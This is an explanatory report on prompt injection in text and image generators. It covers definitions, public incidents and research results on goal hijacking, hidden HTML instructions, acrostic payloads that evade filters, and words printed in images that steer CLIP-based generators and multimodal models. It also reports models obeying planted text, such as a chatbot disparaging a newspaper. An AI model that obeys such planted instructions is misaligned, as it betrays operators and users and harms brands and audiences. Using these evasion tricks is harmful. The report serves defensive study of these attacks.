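# Prompt injection that puts offensive words, hidden shapes or brand sabotage into generated images and text

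## What counts as prompt injection in a generator

Prompt injection is an attack that makes an AI model follow instructions in material it should treat only as data, such as a sentence on a web page, a line in an uploaded file, or words on a sign in a photograph. Most research on it concerns assistants and agents, where a successful attack can leak a user's emails or make an unwanted purchase. In a generator, a system that produces text or pictures on request, the harm is in the output. A user might get a slogan with an unrequested insult in it, a landscape with a hate symbol worked into the hills, or a handbag with a rival brand's logo on the clasp.

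*AI Safety for Creative Tools*, a product page from White Circle, a security vendor that tests and filters AI systems, gives an example in which a client asks an online design tool for a law firm's logo and tells it to hide the word "loser" in the icon for fun. The example ends with the tool adding the word, and the page labels the exchange "prompt injection". The page names no customer and gives no test results, so the example illustrates a category but is not evidence of how often such things happen. Whether the label fits depends on who wrote the instruction to hide the word, what the tool's owner had forbidden, and how the instruction reached the model.

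### From request to picture

A commercial generator rarely passes a user's request straight to the image model. The operator (the company or person who runs the product and whose name is on the output) has already written standing instructions called a system prompt, which the user normally does not see. A logo tool's system prompt might set the house style and forbid insults. A language model reads the system prompt, then the user's request and anything the user uploads or the tool fetches, such as a brief, a reference photo or pages from a web search. The language model writes a slogan itself, but for a picture it often writes a fuller description and passes that to an image model.

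*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2023), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), first covered image and video generators in its January 2025 edition. That edition describes how applications add instructions to the user's words, some to enrich the description and some to enforce safety rules. Newer products do more before generating an image. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a "thinking mode" that uses live web search data and a reasoning model to turn a basic prompt into a researched picture.

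OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (8 September 2026) also describes checks around the generator. A language model first screens the request against policy. A monitor then examines all text and images going into the image tool, and inspects the finished picture before the user sees it. OpenAI analyses uploaded images and prompts together to catch malicious edits. These checks look for policy violations. As the card describes them, none establishes who put the content there, and a rival's logo may not violate any policy.

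The image model at the end of the chain is often a diffusion model. In training, developers add random noise to captioned pictures and teach a network to estimate the noise. To make a new picture, the network starts from pure noise, estimates what does not belong, removes part of it and repeats this over a series of steps. The prompt steers each step. A common method has the network make two estimates, one with the prompt and one without, and then overshoot in the direction of the prompt:

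estimate used = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

A weight w above 1 makes the image follow the prompt more closely. The generator sets the broad layout of light and dark in the early steps and adds fine detail in the late ones. Many systems also accept a guide image, such as an outline or a depth map, which fixes the composition while the prompt determines the subject.

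A common tool for turning the prompt into numbers that such a network can use is CLIP, a model that places images and texts in one numerical space. OpenAI trained it on captioned pictures so that the vectors for a picture and its caption point in nearly the same direction. The match between an image vector a and a text vector b is the cosine of the angle between them, a·b / (|a||b|). Developers use CLIP to guide image generators, and researchers use it to score how well a picture fits a text. Because images and texts share a space, a picture can land close to a phrase and have some of the same effect as the phrase. Alt and colleagues describe attacks that alter an input in one medium until its position in the space resembles that of a malicious input in another.

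An editing model takes an image and a written request, such as "make the sky darker", and produces a changed image. It has to keep most of the source image, so anything in the source, including a mark the user has not noticed, can appear in the result.

### Where data and instructions mix

In *SoK*, a systematisation of research on prompt injection, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) write a language model's input as C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data (retrieved documents, web pages and the output of other software). The model should follow s and u and treat d only as content. An attacker places text x in u or part of d to make the model treat x as a high-authority instruction and respond in a way that violates the rules in s or the original intent of u. Because models sample their outputs, the same x may work on one attempt and fail on the next.

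Researchers add the brackets for their own use, and the model receives a single run of tokens, the word fragments on which it operates. Vendors publish rankings of authority. As Damianakis and Psounis summarise them, the provider's rules come first, then the operator's prompt, then the user's message, while web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files and text quoted inside a user's message have no authority. But models learn this ranking in training, and nothing in the input enforces it. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of threats to generative AI, calls the model a "confused deputy", a program that an outsider can trick into using powers the outsider lacks.

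NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels. It compares the flaw with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands through a data field. BSI's *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2023), a public warning, had already described the weakness as intrinsic to language models built into applications. A better-worded system prompt will therefore not remove the weakness, because the prompt is still part of the same sequence of tokens as everything else.

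According to the BSI, image generators are vulnerable to prompt injection because applications process the user's text with language models and add system-side instructions to it. Alt and colleagues describe the generators as "similarly vulnerable to prompt injections as LLMs" (large language models). NIST also considers attacks on system prompts relevant to text-to-image models.

The BSI guide makes that statement about users who manipulate their own input. Alt and colleagues were more cautious about material planted by outsiders. They wrote that such attacks could in principle occur with image and video generators, but in January 2025 they knew of no realistic scenario in which the generated image or video itself did the harm. Products have changed since then, and a generator that searches the live web before it draws reads text written by strangers, who could plant instructions in it.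 This is a good reason to revisit the BSI's judgement, though it doesn't show that anyone has carried out such an attack. Neither of OpenAI's two system cards reports a test with instructions planted in a retrieved page.

The sources merge again when the language model writes the prompt for the image model. That prompt is a single string that doesn't record which words came from the client, the operator or a file. Once the word "loser" is in the string, an image model that draws it is working correctly, because the failure happened earlier. Alt and colleagues describe a related attack at this step, in which an attacker tampers with the rewriting model so that it adds a brand name to every request, and every picture then shows the brand. Pictures can also carry commands, since a model that reads images also reads the text in them. Injection through words or instructions printed inside an image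 is called typographic injection.

### Attackers, carriers and victims

An attacker can inject a prompt directly, by typing it into the system, or indirectly, by planting it in a page, file or image that someone else gives to the system. Alt and colleagues illustrate the indirect form with an invented case in which a software seller uploads a 20-page datasheet for a paid game to a gaming forum. The seller puts an instruction to praise the game and its price in the middle of the document, where few people read. Teenagers who search the forum with a language model then get a recommendation for the game, although free games offer much the same.

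The datasheet is the carrier, the input that brings the instruction into the system. The recommendation is the payload, the content the attacker wants in the output. (Damianakis and Psounis use "payload" only for the words in the injected text that state the attacker's request.) In the law firm example, the payload is the word in the logo's icon and the carrier is the client's own message.

The BSI guide sorts the people around a model into developers, operators, users and attackers. Generated text and images also involve the owner of any brand that appears in the output and the audience that sees it. One person can fill several of these roles, which changes who is harmed.

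When the attacker is also the user, the victim is usually the operator. For example, someone coaxes a company's slogan tool into writing an insult and posts the result with the company's name still on it. The user loses nothing in that case, but if the attacker plants material for somebody else to upload, the user is harmed first by delivering spoiled work, followed by the client whose brand it was and the operator of the tool. Brand sabotage (output that defaces a logo, insults a brand, ties it to false or hateful content or drops it from recommendations) can also happen without an injection. A user may ask for a competitor's logo with an insult across it, and the tool may comply when neither the user nor the operator objects. This harms the brand owner, and may harm people who believe what they see, but the brand owner never gave the system an instruction that anyone could override.

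### Neighbouring problems

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get a model to produce content its rules forbid. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by objective and position: the jailbreaker is typically the user and wants prohibited content, whereas injection exploits the joining of trusted and untrusted text. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, complained in *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing* (2024) that people kept using one term for the other. His definition, quoted in the blog post *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, requires that trusted and untrusted text have been joined together.

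Alt and colleagues classify an attack by where the rule it breaks is located. Getting round a rule that developers trained into the model is a jailbreak, while getting round one in the instructions placed before the user's text is usually called prompt injection. These criteria agree on most cases but differ on some. A user who talks a tool out of a rule in its system prompt to get forbidden content has carried out both a jailbreak and a prompt injection. Damianakis and Psounis accept that the categories overlap and that neither contains the other.

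OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, defines prompt injection more broadly. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025) includes jailbreaking, as well as direct injections that users commit by accident, with inputs that happen to trigger unexpected behaviour. White Circle defines the risk as users being able to write prompts that bypass safety guardrails, which is much closer to OWASP's usage than to Willison's. The definition matters to anyone reading a vendor's figures, because a company may claim to stop "prompt injection" after testing only with misbehaving users, and such tests reveal little about how its product handles a doctored brief.

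Data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection, when an attacker tampers with training data or model files so that the model itself produces the attacker's content. NIST sorts injection and poisoning attacks by what the attacker controls. Someone who can only send queries can attempt direct injection. Indirect injection requires control over outside resources that the model will read. Control over training data allows data poisoning in the narrow sense, and control over the model's parameters allows model poisoning, which NIST classes separately.

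A planted falsehood is harder to classify. If a retrieved page contains an invented scandal about a soft-drink brand and the model repeats it, the model has correctly treated the page as data, but the data was false. Alt and colleagues classify manipulated content in a model's knowledge base as poisoning. It would be prompt injection if the page contained instructions for the model.

Unwanted output can also come from ordinary misuse or model error, neither of which is an attack on the model. In ordinary misuse, a person uses a generator for harmful ends while it works as designed. Alt and colleagues state explicitly that this is not an attack on AI in the sense of IT security. According to their guide, image generators can also misread spelling mistakes, unusual sentence structures or text within an input image, and may then produce inappropriate or disturbing pictures. An insult in a slogan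 therefore does not by itself prove an attack. To attribute it to one, a tester needs the baseline rate, which is how often the same content appears without an attack.

### Five cases

Prompt injection occurs when someone's material enters the system as data or as a lower-ranking message and the model follows it as an instruction, overriding what the operator or the user had asked for.

The first case is a client who types the "loser" request himself. If he is the only party and wants the word, the tool has carried out his instruction, and the only other instruction he could have overridden is the operator's. If the operator's system prompt barred hidden insults, the request would be a direct injection, though a weak one because it is undisguised. If the bar were trained into the model, the request would be a jailbreak. With no bar at all, it is just an unusual request that the tool fulfilled.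 Damianakis and Psounis state that an attack is not an injection, however it is phrased, if there is no system prompt or user message to override. White Circle shows no system prompt in its example, so only the vendor's own wider definition supports calling it prompt injection. The BSI guide lists pictures with hidden messages under misuse.

The vendor has a point, because its customers are operators, and they have good reason to want to know that its tool will hide an insult in a law firm's logo, whoever asks for it. The person typing might be a disgruntled freelancer who is using the tool to sabotage the firm without its knowledge. The harm to the firm is just as real in that case, but the remedy is to check the artwork and the freelancer, because the model did not mistake other content for an instruction.

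The same line can also be hidden in a document. Suppose a designer uploads the law firm's brief and asks for a logo that follows it, but someone with a grudge has added the sentence about the hidden word to the brief, in white type on a white page. If the tool follows that sentence, this is the plainest form of indirect injection, because an outsider's text, in a file with no authority of its own, has overridden what the designer wanted. This is harder to prevent than the definition suggests, because the designer did ask the tool to follow the brief. The instruction to use navy blue and the instruction to include the insult are in the same file and have the same grammatical form, yet the tool has to follow one and ignore the other. Marking the whole file as data doesn't solve the problem, since the designer wants the tool to follow part of it. The two instructions differ in whether she would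 approve of them if she saw them, which the model can only estimate.

A downloaded photo with a faint logo that an editing model reproduces is a borderline case of prompt injection. The photo is data, and the user never asked for a logo. But the mark contains no words, and Damianakis and Psounis exclude image perturbations without a readable instruction from their taxonomy. The argument for including them is that a model working in a shared numerical space can be steered without readable words. If the editing model only preserves the existing mark, the term "injection" fits poorly, because the model is meant to preserve the source. If the mark causes the model to draw a logo it would not otherwise have drawn, the term is reasonable, because the mark has acted as an instruction.

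Tampering with a model file is clearly data poisoning. The request, the brief and the operator's instructions may be harmless, because the fault was already in the model when it was downloaded. Alt and colleagues point out that people exchange many models through partly public repositories, where an attacker can alter a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) or retrain it on harmful material and pass it on. An operator who screens only prompts and uploads could miss the cause.

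In the last case, from June 2026, researchers at the security firm Mindgard said that ChatGPT had produced sexual and violent pictures from a harmless-looking request, and OpenAI responded with additional safeguards, The Indian Express reported. CybersecAsia's *Generative AI chatbot found to autonomously generate violent images from benign prompts* identifies the system as GPT-5.4. No outsider had planted hidden text or a doctored file, so this was not indirect injection. "Jailbreak" is a fair description of what the researchers did, since they were looking for a way past the safeguards. If an ordinary user got such a picture from an innocent request, it would be the model's own error, and the user would be the first person harmed. Under the wider definition in OWASP's list, that user's request could still count as an unintentional direct prompt injection.

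## Offensive words planted in generated text

The simplest way to make a text generator print an insult is goal hijacking, in which the model prints the attacker's words instead of doing its task. Suppose a company's translation tool pastes the user's text below a fixed instruction to translate into French, then sends both to a language model. If the user's text is an instruction to print "purple teapot", standing in here for an insult, the model receives two conflicting instructions. If it follows the later one, it prints "purple teapot" under the company's name.

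Riley Goodside posted examples of prompt injection on Twitter on 12 September 2022. Willison (2022) reproduced the first example in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In it, GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, printed a taunt instead of a French sentence.

### The tests of 2022

Two months later, Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often such attacks worked on GPT-3 in *Ignore Previous Prompt*. They took 35 prompts for simple applications from OpenAI's page of examples and fed each one an attack with three parts: an instruction to ignore the task, a delimiter (characters that separate the attack from the surrounding text) and the string they wanted the model to print. They kept the attacks simple to find out what a malicious amateur could do.

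The model printed the hateful strings "I hate humans" in 58.6% of attempts and "Kill all humans" in 49.3%, compared with 70.0% for a harmless string. These gaps of 11 to 21 percentage points are larger than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 1.6 to 3.7 points). They are thin evidence for a general rule, however, because the three strings differ in more than their hostility. The lower rates also offer operators little reassurance, since even the least successful string appeared in about half of attempts.

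Adding a ten-character delimiter to the attack raised its success rate from 43.6% to 58.6%. The choice of model mattered more. The attack succeeded 13.8% of the time against text-ada-001, the smallest model, and 58.6% of the time against text-davinci-002, a newer and more capable one. Perez and Ribeiro also pointed out that GPT-3's output is partly random, so an attacker who fails can try again.

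Better models may be easier to hijack because a model has to be able to follow arbitrary instructions before anyone can misdirect it. Sandoval, Fenchenko and Chen (2025) offer this plausible explanation in *Early Approaches to Adversarial Fine-Tuning for Prompt Injection Defense*, based on a replication they ran in 2022. Hijacking worked in about 8% of attempts on GPT-2, an older model that tended to write something related to the attack without carrying it out, and in 46% of attempts on OPT, Meta's counterpart to GPT-3. Their evidence within the GPT-3 family is weaker than they claim. They describe Davinci, the largest model, as about four times as vulnerable as Ada, the smallest, but their tables give 24% for Davinci and 26% for Ada.

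Scoring is harder than it looks. Sandoval and colleagues compared each output with the attacker's text by Levenshtein distance, which counts the single-character edits that turn one string into another, and recorded a success above a set similarity. They needed something of the sort because a grammar checker that does its job properly on a hostile sentence returns the hostile sentence, corrected. Nobody has hijacked the model in that case, but a test that merely searches for the hateful words would count a success. (The words are on the operator's page either way.)

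Attackers soon found a more effective method than a plain order. *Goal Hijacking Attack on Large Language Models via Pseudo-Conversation Injection* (2024) describes adding a made-up reply to the user's request, so that the original task looks finished and the attacker's order looks like the next task. This method beat the simpler attacks on three models from 2024, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5.

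### Text the user never saw

In all these tests, the person who typed the instruction also received the answer, so an insult would harm the operator only if the attacker published it. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker can also reach other people's sessions through indirect injection. A web page carries the instruction, and the user sees only the answer.

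Greshake and colleagues mainly targeted Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which ran on GPT-4. A sidebar in Microsoft's browser let the chatbot read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put their instructions in HTML comments, which are part of a page's source but don't appear in the browser, and kept the pages on their own computers so that strangers would not come across them. Bing Chat then denied that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. When they told it to avoid The New York Times, it also described the newspaper as known for misinformation and cited an article that did not support the claim.

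Researchers built a mock application on GPT-4 and used a planted instruction to make the model talk like a pirate. They also got the model to save part of the instruction in long-term memory, and it talked like a pirate again when a user in a fresh session asked about the last conversation. Pirate speech is harmless, but the same method could produce a contemptuous or bigoted tone. GPT-4's safety training might have resisted that more strongly, but the researchers did not measure this.

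Their most useful finding for an operator is that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak but accepted the same kind of text from a web page, because Microsoft had not filtered retrieved material. An output filter deleted some blatantly forbidden answers halfway through, but the model stayed in its assigned character for later questions.

Greshake and colleagues report no success rates, but say that their prompts often worked at the first attempt, even with spelling mistakes. They also judged automated defamation plausible. In this attack, a planted instruction makes a search chatbot give a false and damaging summary about a named person. They published no example because the topic is sensitive.

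### Public cases

Three days after Goodside's post, Twitter users used prompt injection on a live GPT-3 bot run by Remoteli.io, a site that collects remote job listings. The bot replied to tweets about remote work. Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022) describes how users redirected it to repeat ridiculous phrases. On 15 September, one user mentioned remote jobs and then told the bot to claim responsibility for the 1986 Challenger disaster. The bot publicly took "full responsibility", according to Know Your Meme. Gizmodo reported that others got it to threaten the president. Users injected the instructions directly through tweets, and the operator's own account published the results.

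The case of DPD, a European parcel company, was mostly a customer provoking a chatbot, though it is often told as the same story. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London, could not get DPD's chatbot to connect him with a person. He asked it for a joke and then for criticism of the company, and it called DPD "the worst delivery firm in the world" (Fortune, 2024). It also swore at him when he told it to, according to Silicon UK's *DPD Disables AI Chatbot After It Swears At Customer*. DPD blamed an error after a system update and immediately disabled the AI part of the chat, according to HRD's *AI chatbot calls DPD 'worst delivery firm in the world'*. It also told reporters that the AI had worked successfully for years, TechInformed reported.

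Beauchamp asked for the rude words himself, got them and published them, so nobody had planted them. As with the client who typed the "loser" request, this was direct injection only if DPD's system prompt forbade such language at the time. DPD's explanation doesn't make clear whether the update had disabled such a rule.

The distinction may not help an operator much in court. The University of Sydney (2026), discussing an AI agent at the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths that rambled about its mother, notes that Air Canada once argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity. A tribunal rejected the argument and held that the company owned the chatbot's output. The dispute was about a refund rather than an insult, but the ruling is still discouraging for an operator that wants to disown what its chatbot says.

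The clearest public examples of indirect injection are jokes on LinkedIn. Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, suspected that software was writing the messages he got from recruiters. He added a line to his profile asking any language model to include a recipe for flan, and a recruiter's email included one, according to *Can’t believe this actually works* (The Daily Dot, 2 October 2025). The article says the recruiter's tool had scraped the profile and treated the line as a command. The recruiter was in the same position as the user in Greshake and colleagues' tests.

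In May 2026 a user called tmuxvim repeated the trick with a profile that told AI systems to write in Old English and say "My Lord". Tom's Hardware reported that it worked, and showed a recruiter's message as an example. Both stories show that instructions in a profile can change the messages AI systems write. They can't show how often this happens, because people post the altered messages and not the normal ones.

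It is hard to say how many people plant insults this way. In 2026 Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for planted instructions and found that most of the hits were teaching material about prompt injection. The real ones included pranks that change an assistant's tone. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* lists the malicious aims as search manipulation, blocking AI agents, data theft and deleting files, and does not mention insults. But Google left social media, where the remoteli.io and LinkedIn pranks both took place, for a separate study.

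### Covert payloads

A recruiter who reads a job offer before sending it will easily spot a flan recipe and take it out. An attacker who wants the payload to reach the public therefore has good reason to make it covert, either by disguising it as ordinary text or by hiding the offensive word in the arrangement of harmless words. Philosophy News quotes an author who had hidden an instruction to AI reviewers in a paper and who made the same point, that a reviewer who notices the trick can work around it. The article suggests a made-up citation as something a reviewer would not suspect.

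The largest documented use of covert payloads was by ICML, a major machine learning conference that wanted to catch reviewers who broke its rules on the use of language models. According to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026), the organisers hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper to include two particular phrases in the review. A language model could see the instruction, but a person reading the page could not, so this was technically indirect injection. The chance of picking any given pair of phrases was below one in ten billion, so ICML could treat a review that contained both as strong evidence that the reviewer had used a language model. The Transmitter reported that the conference went on to reject just under 500 papers over violations of the policy.

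An attacker could use the first letters of lines in the same way. Suppose an employee of a bakery uploads a brief and asks for a five-line slogan, and someone has added a sentence to the brief about which letter each line should begin with. The tool returns this:

> Lovingly baked before sunrise  
> Oven-warm on every table  
> Sourdough with a proper crust  
> Every loaf shaped by hand  
> Ready when you are

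The first letters of the slogan's lines spell LOSER. A filter that compares each word with a list of banned words would pass the slogan, because it contains only ordinary words such as "lovingly", "baked" and "sourdough". Searching for "loser" inside longer words would also miss the insult, because its letters never occur in a row here, and would flag every "closer". A programmer could easily add a check that joins the first letters of the lines, but it would also have to cover last letters and the first letters of words. It would have to run on the final layout, because moving the line breaks can remove the insult from the slogan or create one in an innocent-looking paragraph.

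A toxicity classifier scores text using a model trained on examples that people have labelled as abusive or acceptable. It responds to words and their meaning in context, and this slogan is about fresh bread. The classifier also usually receives text as whole words or large pieces of words, so it doesn't receive the column of initials as a unit. The slogan should score about as low as any other bakery advertisement.

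A human proofreader who reads across the lines for spelling and tone will probably approve the text. She is more likely than the software to see the word, particularly on the finished poster, where the capitals stand in a column. But she is only one reader. If one person in a thousand notices the word, about 50 of the 50,000 people who pass a poster will see it, and any of them can post a photograph.

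An offensive word spelled out by the first letters of a five-line slogan is more likely to be deliberate than accidental. If every letter were equally likely to begin a line, a particular five-letter word would appear by chance in about one slogan in 12 million (26⁵). This is only a rough baseline, because real initials are unevenly distributed and checking for any of a thousand rude words would make a match about a thousand times more likely. Even if the word was deliberate, its presence doesn't identify who planted it, which could be someone who tampered with the brief or the employee who asked for the slogan.

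### How often current models print planted text

Two tests from 2026 report results for each model. *Structural Role Injection in Handlebars-Templated LLM Prompts* repeats the old experiment almost unchanged, and counts an attack as successful when the model abandons its task and prints the attacker's marker. The marker never appeared in runs without an attack. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* puts instructions into documents that a model uses to write compliance paperwork, and averages the results over several kinds of attack.

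| Model | Period | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | before 2025 | marker | 97% |
| GPT-4o mini | before 2025 | marker | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | before 2025 | documents | 89.7% |
| GPT-4o | before 2025 | documents | 55.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2025 or later | marker | 96% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 or later | marker | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2025 or later | documents | 10.7% |

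The older models are outdated, and results for the three newer ones vary widely. GPT-4.1 mini was about as easy to hijack as GPT-3.5 Turbo, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never printed the marker. Neither test includes the vendors' largest current models. An operator can therefore learn little from a general claim about "modern AI" and has to test the model it uses.

Claude Sonnet 5's results varied similarly by type of attack. Attacks that tried to override its instructions succeeded 0% of the time, and those in three other categories succeeded between 1% and 5% of the time. The average across all attacks was 10.7%, so the model must have done much worse on at least one other type.

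ICML's figure is harder to reconcile with the good results. Shortly before the conference's submission deadline, its organisers tried the hidden instruction on frontier models, and most of them complied over 80% of the time. The most likely explanation is that ICML's instruction conflicted less obviously with the model's task, since it only added a phrase to the review, whereas a marker test tells the model to abandon its work. Different models and different ways of reading a PDF may also explain some of the gap.

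Disguise alone does not seem to explain why these injections succeed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition to make AI agents take harmful actions. Blunt orders to break the rules succeeded in 3.4% of 50,086 attempts, the same rate as for orders placed in plausible material such as an email (103,305 attempts). If the same holds for text, the content of the attacker's request matters more than how well it is disguised.

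An attack that rarely works on a single attempt can still be likely to succeed over many. If attempts were independent and each had a 3.4% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be 1 − 0.966ⁿ, or about 50% after 20 attempts and 97% after 100. Someone who plants a sentence on a popular page gets a new attempt whenever a model reads it.

The link between ability and vulnerability has changed since 2022. Sandoval and colleagues wrote in 2025 that larger and more capable models were still easier to attack. In the document test, however, small open-weight models (ones anyone can download) were more vulnerable, at 84% to 90%, than Claude Sonnet 5, which was far lower. A model still has to understand an instruction before it can wrongly follow it, but some developers now train their models to rank instructions by source, which GPT-3's developers had not done.

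The marker test and ICML's trials each used a harmless string. Hostile strings succeeded less often in 2022, and developers have since trained models much more heavily against writing abuse, so ICML's 80% probably overstates how often an open slur would succeed. An acrostic is harder for that training to catch because every line is harmless as written. It is also harder to write, since the model has to fit each line to a letter, and ICML's trials do not show how reliably a model would do that when following a hidden instruction.

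## Instructions written inside a picture

An attacker who can't type into a system can print words in an image that somebody else will upload, and a check on the typed request will miss them. In a generator guided by CLIP, a printed word shifts the uploaded picture's numerical description towards the word's meaning, which changes the generated picture in the same direction. A multimodal language model, which takes images as well as text, can read a printed sentence and may obey it. *QuISE* (2026), a paper on defending such models, makes a similar distinction between image text that a model treats as evidence about the scene and image text that redirects it as an instruction.

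### The apple and the iPod

OpenAI's researchers found the weakness in CLIP soon after they built it. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that it was learning to read and suggested attacking it with printed words, according to the credits of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021). In the team's demonstrations, CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when it had a handwritten "iPod" note on it, and a dog as a pizza when the picture included the word "pizza". It also classified a poodle as a piggy bank when dollar signs were placed over it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*.

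Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau (2022), in *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP*, suspected that CLIP confuses written words with the things they name because of its training data. Text on products and signs often appears next to the thing it names, so training on captioned photographs does little to teach a network to tell the two apart. Without being trained to, CLIP could match a picture of a word such as "playground" with a photograph of the right type of scene 15.6% of the time, against well under 1% by chance. When the researchers printed random words and letter strings on photographs of objects, CLIP's accuracy at naming the objects fell from 56.7% to 33.0%.

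CLIP could also match pictures of nonsense strings with the same strings as typed text, so it can read letters without knowing the word. This allowed Materzyńska and colleagues to partly separate reading from object recognition. They trained a matrix to keep the directions in CLIP's numerical space that describe objects and discard those that describe letters. Accuracy rose to 40.6% on the photographs with printed text but fell to 50.4% on clean ones.

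In the SCAM benchmark, misleading text in photographed scenes lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by an average of 26%, according to *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) proposes another way to suppress CLIP's response to printed words.

### How a printed word changes a generated picture

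Some image generators use CLIP to describe the user's source picture. The diffusion model then draws a new picture to fit CLIP's description and the typed prompt. If an attacker prints "hat" on a portrait, CLIP's vector for the portrait moves towards "hat", and the person in the new picture may end up wearing one. No part of the system has obeyed a command here, because a bare noun isn't a command. (A faint logo can have a similar pull without any words.)

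In *Not Just Text*, Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on four such generators. One was UnCLIP, the design behind OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The other three combined IP-Adapter, an add-on that feeds a picture's CLIP vector to a diffusion model, with Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) and FLUX.1-dev. The researchers printed words on 1,000 celebrity portraits and asked for each portrait in the style of a faded film photograph. They then used CLIP to score how well the result matched the printed word, and compared this with the score when the portrait had no text.

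Printing "hat" four times in large type raised the average score from 17.36 to 22.61. The word had no measurable effect in 10-point type but raised the score by 4.15 in 15-point type. Nouns raised scores by about 5.3 on average, compared with 1.2 for adjectives such as "tired" and 1.8 for verbs such as "scream", probably because an object is easier to add to a portrait than a mood. The word's position hardly mattered.

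Words that would embarrass an operator also worked, though less strongly than "hat". "Naked" raised the average score by 2.82, "bloody" by 3.04, "Asian" by 3.21 and "African" by 3.71. "Asian" and "African" can change the apparent ethnicity of the person in a portrait, which a client might notice sooner than an added hat.

The researchers also hid words in black borders above and below the portrait, using a slightly lighter black that a casual viewer would miss. The average gains shrank to between 0.55 and 1.18. Even these averages overstate how widely the effect held across generators. For the hidden word "hat", the average gain of 1.00 came almost entirely from FLUX, whose score rose by 3.55. The scores of the other three generators barely changed, moving by between −0.20 and +0.35.

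Five prompt-screening tools all let the attack through. They examined only the typed request, which asked for a faded film photograph, while the word was in the picture. A filter on the finished images flagged 16.6% of those made with the word "naked" and 4.0% of those made with "bloody". These percentages are hard to interpret as detection rates because some of the unflagged images may have contained nothing objectionable.

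A further test supports the explanation that the effect depends on CLIP. Cheng and colleagues ran Stable Diffusion 3 with a different kind of image encoder and found that the model was less sensitive to printed words. That encoder compresses a picture so that the generator can reconstruct its appearance, and it was not trained to match pictures with captions.

### When the model reads a sentence

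A multimodal language model converts an image into vectors and processes them together with the user's words, so a sentence in the image can reach the model much as a sentence from a web page does. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models* (2025). They printed short instructions in the images, whereas much the same team had previously used single words.

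Their dataset has about 111,000 images, 86,000 for answering questions and 25,000 for generating pictures. In the question tasks, a model has to name an object, give a colour, count things or pick out the largest item in the scene. In the image tasks, it is given a celebrity portrait and has to produce either a faded film photograph or a full-length figure on a stage. For commercial products, which cost more to test, the researchers used 1,200 images for the questions and 240 for the image tasks.

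Each printed instruction had a target, which was the word the attacker wanted in the answer or the attribute they wanted in the picture. For the question tasks, Cheng and colleagues chose two targets they call protective ("sorry" and "unknown"), two harmful ("suicide" and "murder") and two biased ("African" and "Asian"). For the image tasks, the harmful targets were "naked" and "bloody", the biased ones were again "African" and "Asian", and the neutral ones were "glasses" and "hat".

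For the questions, an attack counted as successful only if the model's whole answer matched the target exactly. No model ever gave a target as its answer when the image had no text, which makes the results easy to interpret. In the table, the number before "B" is the size of an open model in billions of parameters.

| Model | "sorry" | "murder" | "suicide" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 90.3% | 85.0% | 79.5% |
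| LLaVA-v1.6-72B | 68.8% | 76.9% | 68.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.5% | 48.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 60.0% | 15.0% | 0.5% |
| Ovis-v2-16B | 39.0% | 51.8% | 25.4% |
| InternVL-v2.5-38B | 26.3% | 10.4% | 8.2% |
| InternVL-v2.5-78B | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so their rates are outdated, and the pattern across target words is more useful. Both commercial models printed "sorry" in most attempts and almost never printed "suicide", while the two large open models at the top of the table printed either word. Safety training is probably the reason, but it seems to have covered some words much better than others, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered "murder" in nearly half of attempts. An operator can't assume that a model that refuses to print one such word will refuse to print others.

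Larger and darker text generally worked better. With the target "sorry", Qwen2.5-VL-72B's success rate rose from 52.3% at 8 points to 90.5% at 20 points, and from 49.0% at 25% opacity to 90.3% at 100%. LLaVA-v1.6-72B's rate rose from 2.0% to 68.8% over the same size range, but InternVL-v2.5-38B did worse at 20 points than at 16.

The text's position affected some models more than others. Qwen2.5-VL-72B gave the attacker's answer in 82% to 91% of attempts wherever the text was. Ovis-v2-34B did so in 31% to 38% of attempts at three of the four positions, but in only 14% at the fourth. Cheng and colleagues used that fourth position as the default for all their later tests, so their main results probably understate how vulnerable Ovis-v2-34B was.

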